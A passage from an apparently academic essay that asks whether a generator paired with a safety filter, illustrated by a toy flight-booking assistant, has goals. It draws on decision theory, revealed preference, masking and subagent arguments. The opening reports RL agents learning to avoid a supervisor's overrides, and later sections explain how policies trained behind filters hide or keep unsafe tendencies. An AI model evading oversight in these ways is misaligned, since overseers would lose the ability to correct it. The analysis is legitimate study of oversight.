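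To test this, they trained each algorithm 100 times in a small simulated task with a supervisor who could override the agent. For each algorithm, all 100 runs ended with the same policy, and the policies matched the table. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept choosing the actions that would have earned the most reward without the supervisor, and they earned the least because the supervisor kept overriding them. The evolution strategy earned the most. The experiment shows that a learner of this kind may find ways to avoid oversight instead of behaving as the overseer intended.

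Ignoring modifications can also lead an agent to choose badly. In another simulated task, an agent could collect a small reward by drinking a bottle of whisky, after which many of its moves would be random. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents drank it because they planned as though they would still control every later move. The other two agents avoided the whisky.

Suppose now that A earns the company $60, B earns $30 and C earns $10, that travellers accept every offer, and that a blocking filter misses A once in a hundred times. Trained beside this filter, a Q-learner would record that A earned $60 whenever A went out, and would propose A every time. It would earn 60 cents per traveller on average and miss the $30 it could get from B. This generator fits the constraint answer very well. It has the goal it would have had without the filter, and the filter only stands in its way. (The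 mathematical guarantee for Q-learning requires every action to happen again and again. If the filter never missed A, the generator would learn nothing about it and keep whatever estimate it started with.)

This assumes that the training log lists the flight that went out. If it listed the flight the generator proposed, A would show average earnings of 60 cents, and the same algorithm would switch to B. The programmer who sets up the log therefore has to answer a question much like the boundary question, and here the answer changes the generator. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar effect in benchmark tests. Training on the executed action improved results when the safety mechanism moved an unsafe action to a nearby safe one, but worsened them when the mechanism substituted a different action.

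### Training with the filter in place

Suppose the company trains the generator to earn as much as possible with a filter that never misses A. With a blocking filter, A earns nothing and B earns $30, so the generator learns to propose only B. A resampling filter discards every A and triggers another proposal, so the generator earns $30 per traveller as long as it never proposes C and proposes B at least occasionally. It earns the same whether it proposes A 99% of the time or never.

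Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, studied this problem in systems where a filter replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one. Many different unsafe proposals then have the same result, so the rewards don't show which is better. They call this action aliasing. Engineers often deal with it by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, but Markgraf and colleagues note that this changes the goal of the optimisation. If every rejected proposal cost the booking generator a dollar, it would have a reason unrelated to commission to avoid A.

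The next table shows what each kind of training would produce in a generator that always finds the best policy. All the filters catch every A, and the resampling filters allow a limited number of tries.

| Training | Proposals | With the filter | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a filter | A | Refusals | A |
| With a blocking filter | B | B | B |
| With a resampling filter | B, perhaps mixed with A | B, perhaps with some refusals | The same mixture |
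| With a resampling filter and a penalty for rejections | B | B | B |

(A limit on tries gives the generator in the third row a slight reason to propose less A, because a long run of rejections ends in a refusal.)

According to the constraint answer, A returns to the top when the company removes the filter. This is true in the first row but not in the second, where the generator keeps selling B even though A now pays twice as much. This generator may still want commission and falsely believe that A earns nothing, which was true throughout its training. If so, it should switch to A soon after it makes a few sales of A. But a generator that always proposes B never sells A, so its behaviour would give us no evidence that it holds this belief.

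Most research since 2021 has treated a policy's adjustment to its filter as something to aim for. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier studies in which a policy that knew nothing of its filter kept attempting unsafe actions and triggering overrides, much as the toy generator keeps proposing A. A perfect filter leaves every safe action alone and replaces all others with safe ones. The paper proves that a policy that earns the most possible reward behind such a filter earns as much as the best policy that never does anything unsafe, provided the same filter stays in place after training. In tests with a simulated car, one of the paper's filters allowed no safety violations in any of five training runs, and the car did at least as well at its tasks as cars trained with standard methods.

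The proof makes the constraint answer precise. The policy and the filter together act like an agent that wants only the reward and can choose only safe actions. But that result applies to the pair. The policy itself may propose reckless actions, because the filter always replaced them during training, and without the filter the policy might crash and earn very little reward. So when the two have trained together, "the generator's goals, limited by the filter" can describe the pair better than it describes the generator.

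In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to four-legged robots that try to run past each other to a touchdown line. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Robots that trained with a safety filter and kept it during matches won more often than robots trained by eight other methods. In *FAITH* (2026), the reward also contains no term for safety, and the policy adapts to the filter only because the filter changes what happens next.

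In most language-model products, by contrast, developers add the filter to a finished generator, so the first row of the table describes these products best and the constraint answer is most plausible for them. That could change even if the filter stayed the same. If the travel company later trained its generator further on the commissions from completed bookings, the generator would start to adapt to whatever the filter lets through.

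### Masks

Philosophers say a tendency is "masked" when something else keeps it from showing. In Mark Johnston's example, packing inside a fragile glass cup holds the cup in shape when someone knocks it, so it doesn't break. The cup is still fragile, though, and will break as easily as ever once someone removes the packing. Alexander Bird, who speaks of antidotes instead, gives an example even closer to a filter. A large enough pile of uranium tends toward a runaway chain reaction, but a safety mechanism inserts boron rods as soon as the radiation rises, and the rods absorb it.

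The filter masks the generator's tendency to sell A in the same way. This case is easier than the cup because the company can check for the tendency without removing the filter. A makes up 60% of the proposals in the log. A generator that has learned to propose B beside a blocking filter is more like a cup that the manufacturer has toughened, because it no longer proposes A and the filter has nothing to mask.

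It is less clear whether the composite has a masked tendency to sell A. The sender of a parcel writes "fragile" on the box because of the cup inside, but the box with its packing survives a fall quite well. Bird, in a later paper with Toby Handfield, doubted that one of a thing's own dispositions could mask another. If they are right, and if the filter is part of the composite, the composite has no tendency to sell A at all. Randolph Clarke argued in 2008 that nobody had given a good reason to exclude interference from within. (His topic was finks, which remove a disposition at the moment it would show, whereas masks leave it in place.)

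Ordinary usage seems to support Clarke. We may call a man hot-tempered even though he has learned to count to ten before he answers, and the counting is as much a part of him as the temper. So the constraint answer doesn't need the filter to be outside the agent, since the composite could include its filter and still have the generator's goals. However, we would hardly say that the man wants, all things considered, to shout.

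### A filter that never fires

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a man called Black who wants another man, Jones, to do a certain thing. Black is ready to force Jones, but only if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never acts. Frankfurt argues that Jones couldn't have done anything else but is still responsible, because Black's presence played no part in why he did it.

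A filter can be in Black's position, able to intervene but never needing to. Suppose the company keeps the resampling filter but installs an honest generator that never proposes A and offers B 75% of the time and C 25% of the time, so the filter never rejects anything. This composite sells B because its generator avoids hidden fees and favors commission, not because the filter would block A if the generator proposed it.

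Travellers get exactly the same offers from this composite as from the original, whose filter rejects 60% of all proposals. But according to the constraint answer, the original assistant's goal is commission, and the new one's goal is commission from honest flights. So anyone who accepts the answer must deny that a system's goals depend only on its policy. The company can tell the assistants apart by counting rejections, or by switching off the filter and seeing whether A appears.

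The comparison with Black is imperfect because Black steps in before Jones has decided, whereas an ordinary filter acts only on a complete proposal. The generator was therefore always free to propose A. Critics of Frankfurt argue that Jones also keeps some freedom, since he must be able to show some sign of deciding otherwise, or Black would have nothing to react to. John Martin Fischer called this a "flicker of freedom" and thought it too slight to be what makes Jones responsible. In the booking assistant, the equivalent of this flicker is an entire offer of flight A. A probe that read the generator's internal states and stopped it before it wrote a word would be much closer to Black.

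### Rewriting the constraint as a value

The most general objection to the constraint answer is that constraints and goals are interchangeable. If the filter's effect can be modeled as part of either the planner or the reward, "blocked seller" and "honest seller" may be two descriptions of the same system.

Moral philosophers have debated this for decades under the name of consequentialising. Some moral theories require people to bring about the best outcome. Others contain constraints, such as a rule against lying even when a lie would do some good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes how to turn the second kind of theory into the first by ranking the outcomes of all permitted acts above those of forbidden acts, then requiring people to choose the top-ranked outcome. The new theory permits and forbids the same acts as the old one. In Schroeder's *Consequentializing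 and Its Consequences*, an absolute ban on lying becomes the view that each person should assign infinite disvalue to their own lies. Applied to the booking assistant, the procedure gives A a utility of minus infinity and redescribes the blocked seller as an honest one.

The philosopher Jamie Dreier concludes that a theory and its rewritten version are the same theory in different notation. If this is also true of sellers, the constraint answer and the new-objective answer don't conflict.

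The rewriting also works in the other direction. If a source proposes A, B and C equally often, and a resampling filter passes A always, B half the time and C one time in six, the output is A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, the same as the generator's. The apparent preference for commission now comes from constraints on a source that has no preferences. Resampling multiplies the probability of proposing a flight by the probability of passing it, and the two factors can't be recovered from their product.

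Robert Nozick called rewriting a constraint as a ranking gimmicky, which is understandable because the ranking comes only from the constraint it replaces. Schroeder replies to Dreier that a moral theory also has to explain why acts are right or wrong. A Kantian and a consequentialist may approve of the same act but disagree about why it is right, the Kantian because it respects people and the consequentialist because it has the best outcome. We can often test competing explanations of an AI system's behavior by changing the factor each one cites.

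The Encyclopedia gives the example of believers who hold that an act is right because God wills it, and that God wills whatever makes people happiest. They approve of the same acts as utilitarians, who think acts are right because they make people happiest. But if the believers became convinced that God willed cruelty, they would have to call cruelty right, and the utilitarians wouldn't. The filter plays the role of God's will in the blocked seller. When the company switches the filter off, A comes back, whereas a seller that hated hidden fees would keep avoiding them.

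A defender of the rewriting could say instead that the assistant gives infinite disvalue to selling whatever an active filter rejects. This goal fits the assistant's behaviour with and without the filter, whereas a goal about fees predicts the wrong behaviour once the constraint is removed. But because the new goal mentions the filter, it effectively restates the constraint, so it isn't an alternative to the constraint answer.

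Infinite disvalue would also leave the seller with no reason to prefer any flight to any other. No check is perfect, so every flight has some small chance of a hidden fee, and a small chance of something infinitely bad is still infinitely bad on average. The assistant can still sell B, because its filter only has to accept or reject each offer. Making the disvalue finite avoids this problem for the seller, but then a high enough commission should persuade it to offer A, whereas the filter rejects A at any commission.

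The test shows that the aversion to hidden fees is in the filter, not the generator. This refutes the claim that the two descriptions differ only in notation. Someone who counts the filter as part of the agent can still say that the agent had the aversion and lost it when the filter was switched off.

The rewriting is also not always possible. Campbell Brown has pointed out that no consistent ranking of outcomes can reproduce a theory that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. The same may be true of a composite if its filter's assessment of each flight depends on which other flights are available.

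## When the pair's choices fit no single ranking

A composite can choose fare x over fare y, y over z, and z over x, even if its generator ranks all the fares and its filter follows one simple rule. This can happen with a comparative filter, whose verdict on an output depends on what else is available. The constraint answer and the new-objective answer both assume that the composite likes some outcomes better than others, so circular choices look like good evidence for the no-goal answer.

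### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their choices. Someone who orders tea when coffee is also available reveals a preference for tea. One order doesn't show much, so economists using the theory of revealed preference check whether a single ranking would produce all of a person's choices from many menus.

Choices fit a single ranking only if the option someone picks from a menu is still their pick when other options are removed. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of a person who chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse. No ranking fits both choices, because brownies would have to be both above and below apple pie.

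If there are finitely many options and we know the single choice from every menu, any choices that pass the test fit a ranking. To build the ranking, we put the choice from the full menu first, remove that option, put the choice from the remaining options second, and so on. The highest-ranked option on any menu was chosen while all the menu's other options were still available, so by the test it is also the choice from that menu.

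Because the toy generator picks at random, we again count a system's most frequent output as its choice. (Luce's axiom about stable odds is a stricter relative of the test for random choices.)

### Ban lists and refusals

A resampling filter with a fixed ban list passes the test. Suppose that only A is on the list and that the assistant refuses if no proposal passes. The composite's ranking is then B, C, refusal, A. For a longer list, we keep the generator's order for the permitted flights, put the refusal next and put the banned flights last. The composite always ends up with the generator's favourite among the permitted flights, which is also the highest option in this ranking. (It needs enough tries for this. With the toy generator's odds, five are enough even when only A and C are available.)

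With a blocking filter that uses the same ban list, the pair's choices fit no single ranking. When flights A and B and a refusal are all available, the generator proposes A two times in three and the filter blocks it, so the most frequent output is a refusal. If the airline withdraws A, the generator proposes B every time, and the filter lets it through. Removing A, which the assistant never sells, therefore reverses the order of B and refusal.

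So a composite can fail the test without a comparative filter. Here, the filter's verdict on each flight and the generator's ranking both stay the same. The choices are inconsistent because the generator selects A before the filter rules it out.

### Two criteria in a fixed order

In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), the economists Manzini and Mariotti studied people who choose by elimination. Such a person has two criteria, called rationales. Under each rationale, one option beats the other in some pairs, but there may be pairs in which neither beats the other. The person drops every option that another option on the menu beats under the first rationale, then uses the second to choose one of those left. The person must use the same rationales in the same order for every menu.

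In one of their examples, an arbitrator has to pick one of three ways to divide an asset. Division c is better than a for some claimants and worse for none, so a is wasteful when c is available. No other pair compares in this way. The arbitrator also considers a fairer than b, and b fairer than c. If the arbitrator first drops wasteful divisions and then picks the fairest one left, the choices are a over b, b over c, c over a, and b from all three. The procedure seems sensible, but no single ranking fits its choices, because the choices between pairs form a cycle.

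The blocking version of the booking assistant fits the same scheme. The first rationale is the generator's ranking of flights. Under the second, a refusal beats A but loses to B and C. When A, B and a refusal are available, the first rationale eliminates B and the second then eliminates A, leaving the refusal. In the resampling version, the filter's rule is the first rationale and the generator's ranking is the second, even though the generator still acts first.

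Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices fit two rationales if and only if they meet two conditions. The first is that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the two menus combined. The second is a weaker version of the consistency test. If someone picks steak when the only options are steak and fish, and also picks steak when a large selection of pizzas is added, they must not pick fish when only some of those pizzas are added. Adding pizzas may lead them to reject steak, but if the full selection doesn't, no part of it can. A single condition combining the two covers cases where some menus never occur. This is useful here because refusal is always an option, so nobody can observe the assistant choosing between A and B alone.

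They also consider longer sequences of rationales. By their theorem on cycles, choices made by any such sequence fail the consistency test if and only if they contain a cycle of pairwise choices. The proof first shows that an option that beats every rival in pairs also wins on the full menu. The earliest rationale that compares it with a given rival must favour it, so nothing eliminates it and it eliminates everything else. The proof then shows that any failure of the consistency test involves either a pairwise cycle or an option that wins all its pairs but loses on a larger menu. The first step rules out the second possibility, so every failure involves a cycle.

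### The fare cycle

Suppose the assistant can book any of three fares. Fare z is non-refundable, fare y is the refundable fare on the same flight, and fare x is on another flight. Commission is highest for z and lowest for y, so the generator ranks z over x over y and proposes them with odds of 6 to 3 to 1. The company doesn't want to sell anyone a non-refundable fare when the same flight has a refundable one, so its resampling filter rejects z whenever y is available.

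| Fares on offer | Generator's favourite | Filter's rule | Most frequent booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x | Doesn't apply | x (75%) |
| y and z | z | Rejects z | y (100%) |
| x and z | z | Doesn't apply | z (67%) |
| x, y and z | z | Rejects z | x (75%) |

The composite picks x over y, y over z and z over x. It also fails the consistency test, because it picks x from all three fares but switches to z when y sells out. Neither part produces the cycle alone, since the generator has an ordinary ranking and the filter's only rule compares two fares on one flight. Manzini and Mariotti (2004) used exactly this pattern in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, an early version of their paper, to show that elimination can produce cycles.

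Such a circle can cost a traveller money. Suppose the traveller holds y, and the assistant may pay $5 to swap the ticket whenever one other fare comes up. It would swap y for x, x for z and z for y, leaving the traveller with the original ticket and $15 less. Philosophers call this a money pump. It works only if the fares come up one at a time, because the assistant would choose x if all three were on offer.

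The result depends on the order in which the rationales are applied. If the generator's ranking were applied first, it would leave only one fare on every menu, so the filter's rule would have nothing to compare and the composite would rank z over x over y. García-Sanz and Alcantud (2015), in *Sequential rationalization of multivalued choice*, report a general result by Houy that if the order of the rationales never matters, the choices fit a single preference.

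García-Sanz and Alcantud allow several choices from one menu, such as everything a person might pick if they faced it repeatedly. On that reading, the fare composite chooses both x and y from the full menu, and both x and z when y sells out. These choices pass the consistency test but still fit no ranking, because x would have to tie with both y and z while y ranked above z.

### Recovering the two parts

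Manzini and Mariotti allow incoherent rationales, so circular choices could come from a rationale that is itself circular. Au and Kawai (2011), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice with Transitive Rationales*, exclude this possibility. They require the first rationale to be transitive, meaning that if it puts a over b and b over c, it also puts a over c. They require the second to be a complete ranking. Choices can still run in a circle even then, and their example is the same as the fare cycle, with the same letters.

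We can also learn about the generator's ranking from the composite's choices alone. Suppose the composite picks a over b when they are the only options. Either the filter dropped b because of a, or the generator preferred a. If the filter drops b whenever a is present, removing b from a menu that includes a never changes the choice. So if removing b from such a menu does change the choice, the generator must prefer a.

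In the fare cycle, the composite picks x over y, and removing y from the full menu changes its choice from x to z, so the generator must prefer x to y. The composite also picks z over x, and removing x from the full menu changes its choice to y, so the generator must prefer z to x. The composite picks y over z, but removing z from the full menu doesn't change its choice. Au and Kawai's identification theorem implies that only one pair of coherent parts fits these choices: a generator that ranks z over x over y, and a filter that drops z whenever y is available. An observer could therefore infer the generator's preference for commission from four choices, without seeing any rejected proposals.

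This is possible only because the pair fails the consistency test. If the filter always banned A and nothing else, the pair would make the same choices as an unfiltered generator that ranked A last.

The observer also has to assume that there are two stages and that both are coherent. Without that assumption, another first stage fits the same four choices. It would drop z whenever y is available and y whenever x is available, but it would not drop z because of x. The second stage would then only have to rank z above x. A company would be unlikely to write such a rule, but a filter trained on examples might learn one.

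Au and Kawai's method can also detect an incoherent part. If the preferences it reveals themselves form a cycle, no transitive filter combined with a complete ranking could have produced the choices. They give an example of choices among four options that two rationales can explain but that fail this test.

### Choices that no sequence can produce

Some comparative filters don't eliminate one fare because of another. Suppose the company worries that its assistant always promotes the best-paying flight, and installs a filter that rejects whichever flight on the menu pays the most, unless it is the only one. The assistant now picks B from A, B and C, but when offered only two flights, it picks B over A, C over A and C over B.

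C is chosen over A and over B in pairs, but not when all three are available, so no sequence of rationales, however long, can produce these choices. The filter rejects B when only B and C are available, but no longer rejects it when A is added. In a procedure based on fixed pairwise comparisons, adding an option can cause more eliminations in the first round but never fewer.

The 2005 version of Manzini and Mariotti's *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* describes other procedures with the same pattern. One is to always choose the middle option on a scale, such as left to right, and to take the higher of the two middle options when there is no single one. Another comes from a story by Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa about a diner who prefers salmon to steak, but orders steak on learning that the restaurant also serves frog's legs. No sequence of rationales fits if the diner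 now ranks the dishes steak, salmon, frog's legs, but two rationales are enough if the new ranking is steak, frog's legs, salmon.

With three options there are 24 possible patterns of choice, since there are three possible choices from the full menu and two from each of the three pairs. Six patterns fit a single ranking. In six more, the choices between pairs form a cycle, and these patterns fit two rationales applied in sequence. The other twelve fit no sequence of rationales. A two-stage description is therefore more permissive than a single ranking, but some patterns would still refute it. The economists Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler allow a different ranking for each menu, which fits every pattern.

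The composite that avoids the top commission is still easy to predict from its two parts, but it can't be described as two fixed sets of pairwise preferences applied one after the other.

### Does a composite without a ranking have no goal?

The answer depends partly on what preferences are. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) distinguishes the behaviourist view that preferences are only a way to redescribe what people do from the mentalist view that they are real phenomena, much as electrons are for a physicist. A behaviourist who finds no ranking in the fare composite's choices may conclude that it has no preference. A mentalist will treat the circular choices as evidence about what goes on inside the composite, and a composite with an ordinary generator could have produced them.

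The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. One of his examples is a dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. The guest's choices fail the test, yet the guest clearly wants an apple and also wants to be polite. If Sen is right, the no-goal argument is somewhat weaker, because we would have to know what the composite is aiming for before we could call its choices inconsistent.

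#### Putting the menu into the outcome

A natural response to the apple example is to treat taking the last apple and taking one of two apples as different outcomes. We can do the same for the fares by splitting z into "z with no refundable fare on offer" and "z although y was on offer". The composite then has a single ranking that fits every row of the table. From best to worst, it is "z with no refundable fare on offer", x, y, and "z although y was on offer".

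The danger is that this trick always works, because if we label every option with its whole menu, no option appears on two menus and no choice can fail the test. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that such a rescue is logically trivial, since the condition holds only because there are no cases to which it applies. They are also dissatisfied with the rules that philosophers have proposed for deciding when two outcomes differ. One such rule counts two outcomes as different if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Dreier objects that a preference that could make sense of someone's choices may not be one that the person has.

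Baccelli and Mongin think a rule based on the agent's actual preferences does better, but that rule is hard to apply to the assistant because the generator treats z the same whether or not y is available, and only the filter distinguishes the two cases. Thoma (2021), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the theory needs some assumptions about an agent's mental states to define the agent's options. Applying this to a composite requires deciding whether a distinction that only the filter makes counts as the composite's own.

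I think splitting z is less trivial than relabelling everything, because it leads to a new prediction. Suppose the assistant can choose whether its search includes refundable fares. It will book x if they are included and z alone if they aren't. Since it supposedly ranks z alone higher, it should exclude them. If it doesn't, the redescribed ranking is wrong. Excluding them would support the ranking, although a generator that wanted commission and had learned how to get z past the filter would also exclude them.

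In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) leave the options unchanged and state the norm separately, as a list of menus, each with the options that nobody may choose from it. The choice then only has to be the best of the permitted options, which is roughly the constraint answer in mathematical form. For the fare composite, the list forbids z on the two menus that contain y, and the generator's own ranking then fits all four choices. The method also works for the filter that rejects the top commission, which no sequence of rationales could describe.

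Explaining choices by a ranking plus a norm is also very permissive. A norm that forbids everything except the actual choice on each menu would make any behaviour rational, whatever the ranking. Yamamori (2013) notes in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm* that the same choices can be rational under more than one norm, and asks when only one norm fits. We usually have to guess a dinner guest's norm, but the company can run its filter on every menu and see what the filter rejects, so the company isn't free to invent a norm that fits.

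This doesn't settle whose norm it is. *Norm-Constrained Choices* (Xu 2007) treats very similar constraints as norms a person has internalised, and also uses the last apple as an example.

#### People and jays

People often choose in circles, picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. In an experiment that Manzini and Mariotti cite, 64% of the subjects did so at least once among only three options. The biologist Thomas Waite found a similar pattern in gray jays fetching raisins from a tube. All the birds preferred one raisin 28 centimetres away to two at 42, and two at 42 to three at 56, but none preferred the one to the three. The jays still wanted raisins, even though their choices fit no single ranking.

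A jay would choose this way if it ignored a difference of one raisin and took the closer food, but went for the larger amount when the difference was two. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky gave a similar explanation of people's circular choices. If this explanation is right, the jay's choices are circular because it pursues two goals, getting food and saving effort, in a slightly crude way.

A defender of the no-goal answer can reply that we credit jays with wanting food because they search for it, carry it off and hoard it, rather than because of their choices between tubes. A few circular choices hardly matter beside that evidence. An assistant that only picks among three fares shows no such wider behavior. This reply seems right to me for the toy assistant, but it depends on how little the assistant does, so it would apply equally to one with a fixed ban list and a flawless ranking.

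#### Two stages that predict

The fare composite's circular choices don't make it any harder to predict. Suppose the airline adds fare w on a third flight, with a commission between those of z and x. We can predict from the two-stage description that the assistant will mostly book w when all four fares are available, and z if y sells out. We couldn't make either prediction if we knew only that its choices fit no ranking.

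Someone who thinks the pair has no goals of its own can accept these predictions and explain them by the goals of the generator and the filter. For Manzini and Mariotti, rationality means applying the same criteria in the same order, and a system might do that with unrelated criteria. The generator aims to earn commission for the company and the filter protects travellers, so the pair's use of both criteria doesn't show that it has a goal of its own.

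But the arbitrator's choices have the same pattern. If we rename division a as fare z, b as x and c as y, the arbitrator and the fare composite make the same choice from every menu, by the same two steps. Most people would say that the arbitrator has the goal of a fair division that wastes nothing, because both of the arbitrator's criteria reflect concern for the claimants. So the circle in the fare composite's choices isn't enough to show that the composite lacks a goal. Anyone who thinks it lacks one needs a further reason, such as how its two criteria are related or where they came from.

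## The filter as a member with a veto

A composite's choices can fail to fit a single ranking even if they never go in a circle. Suppose the travel company's assistant also handles changes to existing tickets. The generator proposes a change only if the new ticket earns more commission. The filter compares the new ticket with the present one and rejects the change if it scores the new ticket as worse for the traveller.

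| Ticket | Commission | Filter's score |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | $10 | 2 |
| Noon | $20 | 3 |
| Evening | $30 | 1 |

The assistant moves travellers from the morning flight to the noon flight, which is better on both counts. It never moves anyone from morning to evening because the filter rejects the change, and it never moves anyone from evening to morning because the generator doesn't propose it. For the same reasons, it never moves anyone between noon and evening. A traveller's final flight therefore depends on the flight they started with.

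### Gaps in a ranking

An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Unlike cyclic preferences, incomplete preferences need not contradict each other. The usual theory of rational choice assumes that preferences are complete. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms.

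In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a test for telling a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. By this test, the ticket assistant has a gap. If the commission on the evening flight rises to $35, the assistant still won't move a morning traveller to that flight, because the filter ignores commission.

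### A committee that cannot be exploited

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that we should expect gaps like these from a committee. His example is an agent that prefers pizza with either pepperoni or mushrooms to plain pizza, and likes pizza with both toppings best. If it has one of the two toppings, it won't trade it for the other. Its preferences contain no cycle, so nobody can make money by leading it through a circle of trades. But Wentworth held that no utility function describes it. Equal utilities for the two toppings would mean indifference, and an indifferent agent would swap back and forth for free.

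The agent behaves like a committee of two in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both must agree to any change. Wentworth claims that any preferences without cycles fit some committee whose members each have an ordinary utility function and a veto. To find the committee, we place the options in a space with one axis per member, so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is higher on every axis. The smallest number of axes that works is called the order dimension. Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, where each trader refuses deals that would leave them worse off.

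The ticket assistant has order dimension two. Leaving ties aside, only one committee of two fits its behaviour. One member ranks evening over noon over morning, and the other ranks noon over morning over evening. These are the rankings of the generator and the filter, so an observer could recover both from the ticket changes alone, though not which part has which ranking. But the observer would learn little about how the system works inside, because a single network with the same gaps would get the same committee.

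### Acceptability checks and comparisons

Wentworth doesn't discuss output filters, so applying the committee to a generator and a filter is an inference from the post. A filter that only checks acceptability is a member with just two levels, pass and fail. It never objects to a change between two flights that pass, such as B and C in the original booking assistant, so the composite keeps the generator's complete ranking of them. (A gap does appear if travellers can arrive already holding flight A. The generator won't propose a flight that pays less, and the filter won't let anyone move to A.)

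A comparative filter like the one for ticket changes has its own ranking, and the composite has a gap wherever that ranking differs from the generator's. This makes the composite easy to misjudge from a single starting point. Some morning travellers move to noon and none to evening, so someone who watched only them might conclude that the assistant ranks evening last. Evening travellers all stay, which might lead someone who saw only that group to conclude that it ranks evening first.

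### Trading vetoes away

Wentworth later changed his mind because of a conversation that the AI researcher Nate Soares describes in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). The dialogue distinguishes systems that nobody can drain of money from systems that also take every certain gain. Suppose one deal takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, while another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first deal and Bob vetoes the second, so a market made up of the two refuses both. But if they accepted both deals, Alice would gain two peppers and could give one to Bob. Soares argues that traders who are smart enough and want the goods will find some way to do this.

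*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) turned the idea into a general argument. In its example, John and David share a pizza and get a few chances to swap it for a randomly chosen one. They swap only if both prefer the new one.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Before anyone offers them a swap, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. As a pair, they would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

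This could be a bad deal for David if chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni come up much more often than chances to swap mushroom for anchovy. So John and David choose at random which vetoes to give up, with probabilities that keep the expected amount of anchovy the same. The only overall effect is that they get less mushroom and more pepperoni, which both of them want.

The three tickets have the same pattern as the three middle toppings, with the generator in David's place and the filter in John's. Suppose half the travellers hold morning tickets and half hold evening tickets. On each of two days, a seat comes free on either the noon or the evening flight, with equal probability. Under the contract, the filter stops rejecting changes from morning to evening. A coin tossed once, in advance, decides whether the generator will propose changes from evening to noon.

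| Final tickets | Morning | Noon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vetoes in force | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Contract, heads (generator gives way) | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Contract, tails (generator doesn't) | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Contract, average | 0% | 50% | 50% |

On average, the contract moves one traveller in eight from morning to noon and leaves the share of evening tickets unchanged. The average commission rises from $23.75 to $25, and the filter's average score rises from 1.875 to 2.

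The company might still object. Of the travellers who started with a morning ticket, 37.5% now end up on the evening flight, which the filter scores as worse than what they had. The company installed the filter to prevent that. The contract is good for both members only if one traveller's gain can make up for another's loss.

### The argument and its gaps

Wentworth and Lorell call a system's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers one state to another but has no preference between a third state and either of them. In the ticket example, the system prefers noon to morning but has no preference between evening and either one. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give evening the same value as both noon and morning while giving noon a higher value than morning.

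Their argument begins by adding two preferences at random. Let p be the probability of adding a preference for evening over morning, and q the probability of adding one for noon over evening. Raising p makes evening tickets more common and raising q makes them rarer. If both are 1, 25% of travellers end up with evening tickets, compared with 50% originally. Keeping p at 1 and lowering q to zero would raise the share to 75%. The share changes continuously, so some value of q in between restores the original 50%, and here it is one half. (If evening had become too common with both at 1, we would lower p instead.)

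Next, they show that a system without strong incompleteness has a utility function. We put states in the same group if the system has no preference between them. If the system prefers a state in one group to a state in another, then it prefers every state in the first group to every state in the second, since any exception would be strong incompleteness. The groups therefore have a single ranking, and a group's rank can serve as its utility. This treats two states as equally good if the system never swaps one for the other, which Wentworth had refused to do in 2019. For instance, noon and evening count as tied after tails.

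A strongly incomplete system can therefore always gain from another contract. Only utility maximisers are stable, unless the bargaining fails.

Wentworth and Lorell list several problems. If people trade specific pizzas, they can benefit from accepting a topping nobody likes, because vegetarians might later trade sausage for it. The argument should then use what each topping is worth given later trades. Those values change as time runs out or news arrives, so the members would need to agree on a policy instead of a fixed ranking. They also need the same beliefs about which offers are coming. John and David also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences of a system that doesn't itself look ahead.

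Commenters on the post raised further difficulties. Contracts take effort to make, and people with private information can't always reach an efficient deal. Some steps are also irreversible, and John won't sign a contract that requires him to die before David can offer anything in return. Another commenter asked whether the argument covers independence, another axiom behind expected utility, and Wentworth didn't know. So even if the argument works, it establishes a ranking of states but not necessarily a consistent attitude to gambles.

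### Who signs for the filter?

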